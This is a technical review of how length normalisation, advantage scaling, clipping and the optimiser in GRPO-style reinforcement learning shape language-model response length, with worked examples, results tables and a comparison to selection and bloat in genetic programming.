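Liu, Yin and colleagues also reversed the length trend by changing the training data, without altering the loss. When they trained the image model with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of questions about science, charts and diagrams, responses became much shorter. When they added the mathematics problems of DAPO-Math-17K, responses grew longer, which they attribute to the more complex reasoning these problems need.

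The data and the normalisation had separate effects on length. On the combined data, responses now grew under both GSPO and LUSPO, but LUSPO's were still consistently longer. A rise in length during a single run is therefore weak evidence about the normalisation, and it is more useful to compare two runs on the same data with different losses.

Changing the data can change the model's accuracy as well as the reward for length. Harder problems make the model wrong more often, and Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that low accuracy leads to longer responses because of the division. But when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, GRPO-style advantages give each kind the same total weight, so having more wrong answers doesn't automatically make the preference for long wrong answers dominate. The simpler explanation, that long answers succeed more often on the mathematics problems, seems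 more likely.

### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the balance between correct and wrong answers by leaving one side out of the update, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The length curves are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to imitate long reasoning from a larger model. Training on correct answers alone made its responses steadily shorter, and training on wrong answers alone made them longer. *EAPO* (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions.

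Tang and colleagues also tried less extreme versions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, keeping both kinds of answer but multiplying the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Responses got shorter when correct answers had more weight and longer when wrong ones did. Doubling the weight of correct answers had a similar effect to halving the weight of wrong ones, so the effect depended on the ratio of the two weights. This is good evidence that the balance between correct and wrong answers affects length, as the explanation for GSPO requires.

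It is less clear that the division by length causes the effect. Tang and colleagues used DAPO, which averages over tokens, as their baseline. If their one-sided runs also averaged over tokens, the division cannot be the cause.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested this more directly. They calculated advantages from the whole group, then removed either the correct or the wrong answers before the update. They ran both versions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO. They did not report response lengths, but they measured how much accuracy fell when they cut the maximum length in testing from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. A larger fall suggests that the model relied more on long answers.

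| Answers in the update | Loss | Fall on AIME 2024, in points | Fall on AMC 2023, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | GRPO | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| Correct only | GRPO | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Wrong only | Dr. GRPO | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Correct only | Dr. GRPO | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Training on wrong answers made the model more sensitive to the limit under both losses. Removing the division reduced the gap between the two kinds of training from 1.51 to 1.20 points on AIME and from 2.35 to 1.68 on AMC, another mathematics competition. The division may therefore contribute to the gap, but the 70% to 80% that remained seems to have another cause. However, the changes are small, and accuracy under a limit measures length only indirectly.

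The limit lowered the original model's scores even more, by 9.58 points on AIME and 10.39 on AMC. By this measure, even training on wrong answers reduced the model's reliance on long responses. Training also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, so answers that needed more room usually could not earn a reward. That pressure probably outweighed any tendency for responses to grow longer.

Several other causes could explain why correct and wrong answers affect length differently. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers favours the most efficient route to a solution. Without the division, this explanation works only if correct answers are shorter than wrong ones, because the update does not otherwise favour short answers. But if wrong answers are longer, making them less likely should also shorten responses, and in the experiments it lengthened them. The effect on the end token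 that Fatemi and colleagues describe might also make the model more likely to continue.

Some of the changes in length may also be side effects of poor training. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working through the problem when trained only on correct answers, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong ones. One-sided training can change the model's output so much that length alone is difficult to interpret.

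Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method, filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In this method, the model generates answers, a checker labels them as correct or wrong, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. A second version also lowers the probability of the wrong ones, with equal fixed weights for both. Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four numbers to reach a target.

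Under GRPO and the two-sided version, wrong answers first became shorter and then grew substantially, while correct answers lengthened only slightly. When training used only correct answers, both kinds of answer stayed at similar lengths. Samineni and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers, combined with equal credit for every token and division by length, caused the growth.

Their comparison suggests that wrong answers play a role, but it does not isolate the effect of the division, because they did not run the two-sided method without it. Each run also got a different set of problems wrong. GRPO solved 71% of the test puzzles, the two-sided version 66%, and the version with only correct answers 54%. The puzzles that GRPO still got wrong were therefore probably harder on average, which could explain part of the length of its wrong answers.

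### Sequence averaging and token averaging

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares sequence averaging with token averaging and tracks the lengths of correct and wrong answers. Its main set-up makes only one update for each batch of responses, so the ratios stay close to 1 and clipping should have little effect.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, sequence averaging left wrong answers much longer than correct ones and made training unstable. DRPO, another loss that divides by response length, gave the same result, even though it is designed to favour short correct answers. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, training was stable with both losses. The length gap on Qwen3-1.7B-Base agrees with the Dr. GRPO experiments, although the instability may have lengthened some wrong answers.

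Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how much their answers to the same prompt varied in length. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the distilled one. If the lengths were roughly lognormal, a response one standard deviation above the median on the log scale would get about a sixth of the weight of a response one standard deviation below it for the base model, and about two fifths for the distilled model. Dividing by length therefore matters more for a model whose answers vary widely in length, so Verma's advice to switch to sequence averaging is especially risky for such a model.

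Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, made the same comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base and on Qwen3-8B, which had further training after pretraining. Token averaging gave better accuracy on the base model, while sequence averaging did better on Qwen3-8B with most datasets. These results suggest that the best normalisation depends on the starting model, but they do not show which loss produced longer answers, because the study compared accuracy rather than length. Huang and colleagues relate the choice of normalisation to how much lengths vary and to the gap between correct and wrong answers.

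Nohara and colleagues also tested Group Filtered Policy Optimization, generating 16 responses and training on only the shortest eight. On both models, responses were longer than under token averaging without the filter. They suggest that the filter removed long wrong answers from the update, so training no longer penalised them. In genetic programming, a length filter removes rejected programs from the population, but a language model can still generate responses like those left out of the update.

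In another test, Nohara and colleagues reversed the direction of length change by changing only the batch settings. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time and using each batch for 16 updates, responses became shorter and accuracy fell. When they generated responses to 64 prompts at a time and made one update per batch, responses grew throughout training and accuracy stayed stable.

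They link the shrinkage to a growing mismatch between the probabilities calculated by the generation software and those calculated by the training software. Repeated updates also allow clipping to take effect, and DAPO's settings allow larger increases in probability than decreases. The same imbalance that Liu, Yin and colleagues describe in GSPO might therefore have contributed, although this experiment did not test for it.

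### When the effect changes direction

Unequal clipping can explain why dividing by length shortened responses in GSPO, but not why it lengthened wrong answers in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers start with equal total weight. A difference in how much correct and wrong answers vary in length could explain the GRPO result.

Suppose that in the four-answer example both correct answers have 200 tokens, while the wrong ones still have 100 and 300. Dividing by length now treats the correct answers equally but still penalises the short wrong answer more than the long one. If the changes in probability are again inversely proportional to length, one update raises the mean length from 200 to 205.1 tokens. Without the division, the mean stays at 200. If the correct answers vary in length instead of the wrong ones, the division lowers the mean to 195.1.

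Removing the division should therefore shorten responses when wrong answers vary more in length or have more influence on the update, and lengthen them when correct answers do. This prediction fits the results for both Dr. GRPO and LUSPO, but it still needs to be tested by measuring the spread of lengths separately for correct and wrong answers before changing the loss. Responses may also grow or shrink for other reasons, such as longer answers earning more reward.

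The evidence is still limited. Most comparisons appear to use one training run per setting, and the published configuration for *Tricks or Traps?* lists a single random seed. Chance can strongly affect such runs. When Nohara and colleagues tested one length penalty, training failed the first time and succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings. The largest model tested has 30 billion parameters, and nearly all the models are Qwen models or derived from them.

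Response length measured during training can also mislead. *NGRPO* (2025) compared several training methods, including DAPO, which discards prompts that the model always answers correctly. DAPO's responses were longer than GRPO's during training because the problems it kept were harder. On a fixed set of test problems, however, responses became steadily shorter under both methods.

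## Does the unnormalised objective remove the bias?

Constant normalisation removes the length bias caused by dividing by response length. Maximising expected reward still changes response length whenever long and short responses score differently.

### What the exact gradient contains

The REINFORCE derivation adds up a response's token gradients without dividing by their number. One complication is that GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes the response being scored. Liu and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean gives (G−1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses. The model writes those independently, so their mean is a valid baseline. If J is the expected reward for a prompt, constant normalisation without the division by standard deviation gives

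expected update = (G − 1)/(G × C) × ∇J

The factor in front is the same for every prompt, so it acts like a learning rate. The update is unbiased in the sense that its average over the responses the model might write points along the gradient of expected reward. Token averaging is not exactly unbiased because its divisor includes each response's own length, but in a large batch one response hardly changes the total.

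Dividing by length changes the result, as *TSBPO* (2026) shows:

E[ (r − b)/L × ∇ log π(y) ] = ∇E[r/L] − b × ∇E[1/L]

When each response's update is divided by its length L, the baseline b no longer cancels, because the average of 1/L depends on the model's parameters. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one token and two tokens long, and both are wrong and score zero. Let q be the probability of the longer one, and let b be an average reward taken from other prompts. The average of 1/L is 1 − q/2, so the expected update is (b/2) × ∇q, and training makes the longer response more likely even though both score the same. Without the division, the expected update is zero. GRPO avoids this case because it takes its baseline from the same prompt, so every advantage in a group of wrong answers is zero.

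A related effect does occur within GRPO groups. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) consider responses that begin with the same words. In the earlier group of four, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so with equal weights the updates to a shared opening cancel. With sequence averaging, the opening gets a total weight of 1/100 + 1/300 − 1/200 − 1/600 = 1/150, so the update makes it more probable even though it appears equally often in correct and wrong responses.

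### Faithful to the reward, but not neutral about length

If all possible responses to a prompt are equally likely and training can change each one's probability separately, an exact gradient update changes mean length in proportion to the covariance between reward and length. In the group of four, correct responses average 200 tokens and wrong ones 400, so an exact update shortens responses. If the correct responses were longer than the wrong ones, the update would lengthen responses.

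*Cliff* (2026) similarly concludes that GRPO encourages longer responses only when correct responses are longer than wrong ones. It describes GRPO as a "faithful amplifier" of whatever relation between correctness and length exists in the model's own responses. This conclusion fits an update that weights all tokens equally, but it does not hold for sequence averaging. In the earlier example, with two correct answers of 200 tokens each and wrong answers of 100 and 300, correct and wrong answers had the same average length, and dividing by length still made responses longer.

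Length growth under an unbiased objective is therefore not a sign of leftover bias. Long answers may simply have earned the reward more often, which would explain both the early growth under Dr. GRPO and the longer responses that Liu, Yin and colleagues obtained with LUSPO.

In *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (July 2026), Ding and colleagues argue for a more general conflict between a correct gradient and length neutrality. According to Schwab's *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026), they study whether the two are compatible for different classes of policy, and they state their assumptions about what a policy can represent.

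A simple case, separate from their theorem, shows how raising the success rate can conflict with keeping the mean length fixed. Suppose a model can give only two answers, a correct one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 300. Any update that raises the success rate also lowers the mean length. If the model instead has one correct and one wrong answer at each length, all equally likely, the exact gradient raises the success rate without changing the mean length, because length no longer predicts reward.

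### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which has a separate effect. When k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G−k))/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, leaving length normalisation aside, GRPO's update for a prompt is σ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong responses. Without the division, the factor is σ². The table compares this factor with its value for an evenly split group of eight.

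| Correct responses out of 8 | With division by σ | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 66% | 44% |

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these prompts more weight than the exact gradient does, but groups split evenly between correct and incorrect answers still get the most.

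With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, does not bias the direction of the expected update for any single prompt. If J is the probability of a correct response, the average log-probability gradient is ∇J/J for a correct response and −∇J/(1−J) for a wrong one. Making correct responses more likely and making wrong ones less likely therefore move the policy in the same average direction, whatever the balance between them. Dividing by σ changes only how much each prompt counts, so it can affect mean length only through that weighting. In large groups, it amounts to maximising the sum of arcsin(√J) over prompts instead of the sum of J.

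In experiments by Tang and colleagues, training on only correct answers shortened responses and training on only wrong ones lengthened them. By the same reasoning, though, both kinds of training should have the same average update direction for each prompt when there is no division by length. If those runs averaged over tokens, the difference would have to come from something else, such as clipping, repeated updates or different weights for easy and hard prompts.

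Fatemi and colleagues calculate that when only one response in a group is correct, dropping the division by σ shrinks the advantages up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128, far more than in a group of eight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing the bias from dividing by σ and by response length, in exchange for noisier gradients.

### When dividing by length lowers the success rate

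A biased update can still improve a model, though less directly than the exact gradient would. But Schwab shows that dividing by length can produce an expected update that reduces the success rate.

In Schwab's example, a model given a single prompt fails after 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds after one step with probability 0.1, and succeeds after 100 steps with probability 0.8. The baseline is the success rate, 0.9. The model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each outcome, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The expected change in each logit is the outcome's probability times the difference between its weight, (r − 0.9)/L, and the average weight of 0.0099. The table gives the changes per unit of learning rate for a very small step.

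| Outcome | Weight | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, 100 steps | −0.009 | −0.00189 | +0.00031 |
| Success, 1 step | 0.1 | +0.00901 | +0.00140 |
| Success, 100 steps | 0.001 | −0.00712 | −0.00171 |

The short success has such a large weight that both other outcomes fall below the average. The long success is eight times as likely as the failure, so its logit falls faster, and it loses probability to both the short success and the failure. Without the division, the same small step would raise the success rate by 0.0146 per unit of learning rate.

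The reversal happens only when the outcomes differ greatly in length. With these probabilities, the two longer outcomes must be at least 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked a grid of 1,176 sets of probabilities. Dividing by length lowered the success rate in none of them when the longer outcomes had 10 steps, in 156 when they had 100, and in 197 when they had 250. These counts are weak evidence of how often this happens in real training, where a model has many more possible responses.

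The reversal comes from variation in length among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. A difference in average length between the two groups is not enough to cause it, because if all correct responses had one length and all wrong responses another, the length-divided update would still point along the exact gradient. In earlier experiments, the same variation within groups seemed to determine whether removing the division shortened or lengthened responses.

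Schwab's positive result is that, with any baseline between 0 and 1 that all prompts share, the length-divided update never lowers the success rate to first order. This requires that training can control the probability of every outcome independently and that each outcome is always correct or always wrong. It also requires the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits. In the example, the numbers in the logit column then become the changes in probability, so failure becomes less likely.

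A language model does not meet the first condition, because its responses share parameters. When Schwab restricted the three-outcome model to a single parameter, even the natural gradient lowered the success rate. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) finds a similar dependence on what the model can represent, for a different objective that fits log-probabilities by regression. Weighting responses by 1/L in that objective leaves the ideal policy unchanged, but if the model cannot match that policy exactly, the weights affect where its errors fall.

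The effect on a whole training run may also differ from the effect on its first step. Schwab trained a nine-parameter policy on an artificial task with three kinds of request, starting from an average reward of 0.855. The policy could finish in one step or take a longer path of 50, 100 or 150 steps, depending on the request. The table gives averages over 32 runs with batches of 32.

| Update | Change in reward after 512 attempts | Reward after 8,192 attempts |
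|---|---|---|
| No division | +0.0213 | 0.9546 |
| Division by each attempt's length | −0.0036 | 0.9714 |
| Division by the mean length | +0.0212 | 0.9538 |

Dividing by each attempt's own length lowered the reward at first but produced the highest reward by the end. The same pattern appeared at half and double the learning rate. In this task the one-step path always earned full reward, so a preference for short successes probably helped in the long run. Dividing by the mean length gave almost the same results as no division, which confirms that the individual lengths cause the difference.

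### Changing the baseline instead

Another option is to keep the division by length and change the baseline so that it fits. A length-weighted baseline is

b = E[r/L] / E[1/L]

which is the success rate when each response counts in inverse proportion to its length. Schwab shows that the expected update then equals E[1/L] times the gradient of b, so a small step raises this weighted success rate. With the ordinary mean as the baseline, by contrast, the length-divided update is generally not the gradient of any objective.

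In the three-outcome example, the length-weighted baseline is 0.991 instead of 0.9. This gives the short success a much smaller weight, and a small step also raises the ordinary success rate, by about 0.0001 per unit of learning rate. That increase is not guaranteed in other cases, because the weighted rate mostly reflects performance on short responses. According to Schwab, the company Cognition uses a length-weighted baseline for its SWE-2 model, but to reduce noise rather than to correct this bias.

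### Balanced aggregation

For Huang and colleagues' balanced aggregation, let M₊ be the average of the token contributions m over all tokens in the correct responses, and M₋ the same average for the wrong ones. Then

loss = −[ (k/G) × M₊ + ((G − k)/G) × M₋ ]

With GRPO's advantages, each side has a total weight of √(k(G−k))/G, as under sequence averaging. For rewards other than 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues replace the number of responses on each side with the sum of their absolute advantages, and weight the token averages by advantage.

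Schwab's analysis helps show how much of the length bias balanced aggregation removes. In a large group, the token totals hardly depend on any one response, so all correct responses have nearly the same weight and all wrong responses have another. The expected update for a prompt with 0/1 rewards then points along the exact gradient. The correction can fail in a small group. If only one response is correct, M₊ averages over that response's tokens, which divides by its length exactly as sequence averaging does. On problems the model rarely solves, balanced aggregation therefore still gives a short correct answer more weight than a long one.

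Huang and colleagues compared the three methods on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on six benchmarks at the best point and at the end of each run.

| Training problems and model | Point in the run | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best | 35.78 | 35.95 | 36.34 |
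| | End | 34.46 | 33.64 | 34.24 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | Best | 49.47 | 48.76 | 49.28 |
| | End | 44.81 | 43.60 | 46.95 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best | 34.05 | 35.39 | 34.23 |
| | End | 31.72 | 32.92 | 33.19 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | Best | 48.12 | 48.42 | 48.79 |
| | End | 46.14 | 43.49 | 46.40 |

Balanced aggregation had the highest accuracy in five of the eight rows. It also scored highest in five of eight comparisons on a second measure, how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris, token averaging scored highest in three of the four comparisons across the two measures. With Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, balanced aggregation had the lowest final score on the second measure, 55.50%, compared with 55.57% for token averaging and 57.30% for sequence averaging.

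Balanced aggregation had its clearest advantage with Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k, where it led by 2.1 points in final accuracy. Its other leads in the table were all below half a point, and Huang and colleagues do not estimate how much results vary between runs. Balanced aggregation looks like a reasonable default, particularly for stability late in training, but the results fall short of the consistent improvement that the paper describes. The results also measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether balanced aggregation makes responses longer or shorter.

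### Noise from long responses

An unbiased update can still be noisy, and long responses contribute most of the noise. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B and found that the variance of a response's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. For the group of four responses, their formulas imply that token averaging and constant normalisation each produce about 22% more noise, relative to the size of the expected update, than sequence averaging.

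They propose giving response i the weight

(1/M) × L_i^(−α) / Σ_j L_j^(−α)

where M is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives constant normalisation, and setting it to 1 minimises the noise under their assumptions. He and colleagues call the method unbiased for every α because the weights always add up to 1/M. However, their proof treats the lengths as fixed and assumes that short and long responses have the same expected gradient. Length is part of what the model samples, so this need not be true. When α is 1, the weights within a group are proportional to those of sequence averaging, so the preferences for short correct answers and long wrong ones remain.

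The reduction in noise may still be worth some bias. On the Countdown puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. With He and colleagues' weights, it reached the same accuracy after 375.

### Clipping and the optimiser

The unbiasedness result is exact only for the first update after the model generates its responses. In later updates, clipping affects correct and wrong responses differently, whatever the normalisation.

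Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) point out in *ReSPO* that the probability ratio ρ also distorts the weights, because it multiplies each token's gradient. If a token in a correct response has become a hundred times less likely, its gradient gets a hundredth of the weight, just when training should be restoring its probability. If a token in a wrong response has become much more likely, clipping does not limit its growing weight. Small changes accumulate over many tokens, so the probability of a long correct response can fall especially far.

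Chen and colleagues replaced clipping with a smooth weight that keeps such responses in the update, and did not divide by length. Early in training, correct responses lengthened faster than under the comparison methods. Two of those methods, GRPO and GSPO, divide by length, so part of the faster growth may come from dropping the division rather than from the smooth weight.

The effect of normalisation also depends on the optimiser. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that, under AdamW, multiplying all rewards by the same number leaves the steps almost unchanged. The constant C in constant normalisation should therefore have little effect, and AdamW should also offset much of the gradual shrinkage in updates that sequence averaging causes as responses lengthen. AdamW cannot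 undo the difference in weight between short and long responses in the same batch, because it receives only their combined gradient.

There are two exceptions. A penalty for diverging from a reference model does not scale with the reward, so changing the reward scale changes the penalty's relative weight. AdamW also adds a small constant to its divisor, typically 10⁻⁸ but sometimes 10⁻⁵, which could slow training if a large C makes the gradients very small.

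AdamW also rescales each parameter separately, so even an unbiased gradient does not produce a step exactly along the gradient of expected reward. Its momentum, a running average of past gradients, weakens clipping. Fontana and colleagues show that after clipping has reduced the current gradient to zero, momentum keeps moving the parameters in the direction that triggered the clipping.

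## Is a length-normalised loss more like crossover or more like selection?

A length-normalised loss is more like selection. Crossover produces programs of new lengths, whereas dividing the loss by length only changes how much probability each response gains or loses. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update from that prompt, so dividing by length has no effect.

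### Responses as a population

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The equation treats the probability p_i of each response as the frequency of a type in a population:

rate of change of p_i = p_i × (f_i − average f)

A response gains probability if its fitness f_i is above the average. Rad and colleagues conclude that GRPO amounts to "pure selection" when the checker makes no errors. Their update weights each response's log-probability by its advantage alone, without dividing by length. Schwab applies the equation to a length-divided loss, but to study the success rate. The calculation of mean length below is original.

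Suppose training can change each response's probability separately and follows the natural gradient. The fitness f_i is then the weight that the loss puts on the response's log-probability. Multiplying the equation by each response's length L_i and adding up the results gives

rate of change of mean length = Cov(f, L)

This is the selection term of Price's equation. The transmission term is zero, because the update doesn't change any response's length.

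With constant normalisation, f is A/C, and mean length changes in proportion to Cov(A, L). Token averaging gives the same result with the mean length in place of C. With sequence averaging, f is A/L, and since the advantages average zero,

Cov(A/L, L) = E[A] − E[L] × E[A/L] = −E[L] × Cov(A, 1/L)

Sequence averaging therefore compares inverse lengths rather than lengths, which gives short responses the most weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, token averaging shortens responses if the correct ones have the lower mean length, whereas sequence averaging does so if they have the lower harmonic mean length, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/L.

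Token averaging and sequence averaging can move length in opposite directions. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four responses, two correct ones of 200 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 400 tokens. The wrong responses have a mean length of 250, which is above 200, so token averaging shortens responses, at a rate of 0.11 tokens per unit of step size. But the harmonic mean of their lengths is 160, which is below 200, so sequence averaging lengthens responses, at a rate of 0.14.

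### The group of four

The correct responses in the earlier group have 100 and 300 tokens, and the wrong ones have 200 and 600. If these are the only possible responses and all are equally likely, the model gives the following rates per unit of step size.

| Quantity | Sequence averaging | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of correct responses | −0.33 | 0 |
| Mean length of wrong responses | +0.33 | 0 |
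| Share of correct responses, in percentage points | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Mean length of all responses | −0.50 | −0.33 |

Token averaging changes the overall mean length only by raising the share of correct responses, which are shorter. Sequence averaging does this too, but it also shifts probability towards the short correct response and the long wrong one. In this group the effects of those two shifts on mean length cancel, so the whole fall of 0.5 again comes from the growing share of correct responses.

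The shifts don't always cancel. Within the wrong responses, mean length rises at a rate of

|A| × (E[L] × E[1/L] − 1)

where both averages are over the wrong responses. The bracket is zero if they all have the same length and grows as their lengths spread out in relative terms. Correct responses shorten by the same formula. GRPO's advantages give both classes the same total weight, so the class with the greater relative spread has the larger effect on the overall mean, which supports the explanation suggested earlier for the opposite results of Dr. GRPO and LUSPO.

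The result also strengthens the earlier objection to Liu, Yin and colleagues' claim that low accuracy lengthens responses. In this model, accuracy affects how fast length changes but not the direction, provided the baseline comes from the same prompt and the lengths within each class stay the same.

Whether the effect counts as selection in Price's equation also depends on what a researcher treats as an item. If the items are individual responses, all of the change is selection. If the items are the two classes, "correct" and "wrong", their mean lengths change, and those changes appear in the transmission term. A researcher who records only the average length of correct and wrong answers could therefore mistake a reweighting of existing responses for something like crossover.

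### When every reward is equal

Crossover and loss normalisation differ mainly in what they do when fitness is flat. Even without selection, repeated crossover pulls a population towards a particular distribution of lengths. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes this pull as strong enough to overpower selection.

GRPO has no such effect when all responses to a prompt get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero and stays zero when divided by length, so the division does not change the model's distribution of lengths for that prompt.

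Random rewards are in some ways a closer match to flat fitness, because a genetic programming system still picks parents by chance when all programs score the same. Suppose a checker marks two of the four responses in the group correct at random. Averaged over the six possible pairs, the change in mean length is zero under both rules, although a single update can change it by up to 0.5 tokens per unit of step size under token averaging and 0.75 under sequence averaging. Rad and colleagues compare such chance effects to genetic drift. These effects shrink with the square root of the number of responses, so a group of 64 has half the random variation of a group of 16.

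The result changes if the baseline b comes from other prompts, as in the earlier example with two wrong responses. For a prompt that the model always fails, dividing by length then makes mean length grow at a rate of

b × (E[L] × E[1/L] − 1)

The bracket is 0.5 for four equally likely wrong responses with the lengths in the example. Responses to a prompt that the model always solves would shrink for the same reason.

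This case matters in practice because some newer methods generate only one response per prompt and so have no group to compare it with. According to Schwab, NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE takes its baseline from a batch of different prompts and averages over the tokens of each response. It also filters responses and uses an adaptive optimiser, so the formula can't determine how much its responses would grow.

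Such growth is optimiser-induced in the causal sense, since the score doesn't favour longer responses. But it happens entirely through changes in the probabilities of existing responses, so it counts as selection under Price's equation. The two classifications differ here, as Frank's point about reproductive success suggested they might. "Distorted selection" describes the mechanism better than "a second operator".

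### What the model leaves out

A real language model can't change each response's probability separately, because its responses share parameters. At the opposite extreme, a single parameter could control the chance of stopping at every position in every response. A calculation in *Cliff* helps with this case. A response of L tokens has L − 1 tokens that continue it and one that ends it. Giving each token its response's advantage, and subtracting the ending tokens from the continuing ones, gives a total pressure towards length of

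Σ A_i × (L_i − 2) = Σ A_i × L_i

because the advantages add up to zero. *Cliff* makes this calculation for equal token weights. Extending it to sequence averaging gives −2 × Σ A_i/L_i. Up to a positive factor, these are also the exact gradients for a model with a single stopping probability. Both totals have the same signs as the covariances above, so the direction of the overall change is the same at both extremes.

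The changes within each class are less robust. With a single stopping probability, correct and wrong responses must lengthen or shorten together, and in the group of four both would shorten. Sequence averaging can lengthen wrong responses while shortening correct ones only if the model can treat them differently, for example because they begin with different words. *Cliff* also points out that responses cut off at the maximum length have no ending token. They almost always earn no reward, which adds some pressure against length.

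Because prompts share the model's parameters, training on one can also change the responses to another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small model to answer in one of two personas, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, even though the underlying questions were the same. So even if all responses to a prompt earn equal rewards, updates from other prompts can change their lengths.

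Rad and colleagues show that the ordinary gradient favours changes to the probabilities of common responses over rare ones, compared with the natural gradient. In the group of four, all responses are equally likely, so the choice of gradient affects only how fast the probabilities change. But suppose that a correct and a wrong response of 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.4, and a correct and a wrong response of 300 tokens each have a probability of 0.1. Even with constant normalisation, the ordinary gradient then shifts probability towards the shorter, more common response among the correct ones and towards the longer, rarer response among the wrong ones. Correct responses therefore get shorter on average and wrong ones get longer, as they do under sequence averaging.

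Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result for a mixture of fixed policies. If two of them are equally good and no other is better, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. Individual short responses tend to be more probable than long ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. It is unclear how far the result carries over to a real model, whose parameters don't correspond to single responses. Still, shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones don't by themselves prove that the loss divides by length.

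Experiments with random rewards also show effects that the model does not capture. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with rewards unrelated to correctness, and its accuracy rose only from 12.8% to 13.4%, averaged over five runs, which fits neutral drift. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, instead found average gains that depended on the starting model. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so something in the model must have turned chance updates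 into improvement. These results concern accuracy, but a similar tendency could affect length.

Clipping might contribute to such a tendency. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping doesn't affect the main direction of change when update steps are small compared with the clipping limits. That condition may fail for GSPO, whose limits are much tighter than GRPO's. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a disputed theory that clipping favours tokens that are already likely. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing once it passes 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit. If the theory is right, clipping would further distort selection, even when rewards are random.

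Momentum arguably resembles the transmission term more than loss normalisation does. Frank groups momentum with the parameter changes in the second term of Price's equation, which describes transmission, and groups the gradient with the first, which describes selection. Loss normalisation changes the gradient, which places it closer to selection. This is support by analogy only, because Frank's trait is the parameters rather than response length.

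### Long wrong answers and inactive code

The diluted penalty on long wrong answers that Samineni and colleagues describe resembles the protection that inactive code gives a program, although loss normalisation doesn't work like crossover. If inactive code triples a program's size, a random cut is a third as likely to hit the important nodes, and if a wrong answer becomes three times as long, the penalty on each token falls to a third. The extra length doesn't have to improve the score in either case.

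The main difference is that inactive code protects good programs, whereas sequence averaging protects long answers only when they are wrong and disadvantages long correct ones. Protection by inactive code has no such opposing effect, which may be one reason why bloat is so common in genetic programming while sequence averaging can either lengthen or shorten responses.

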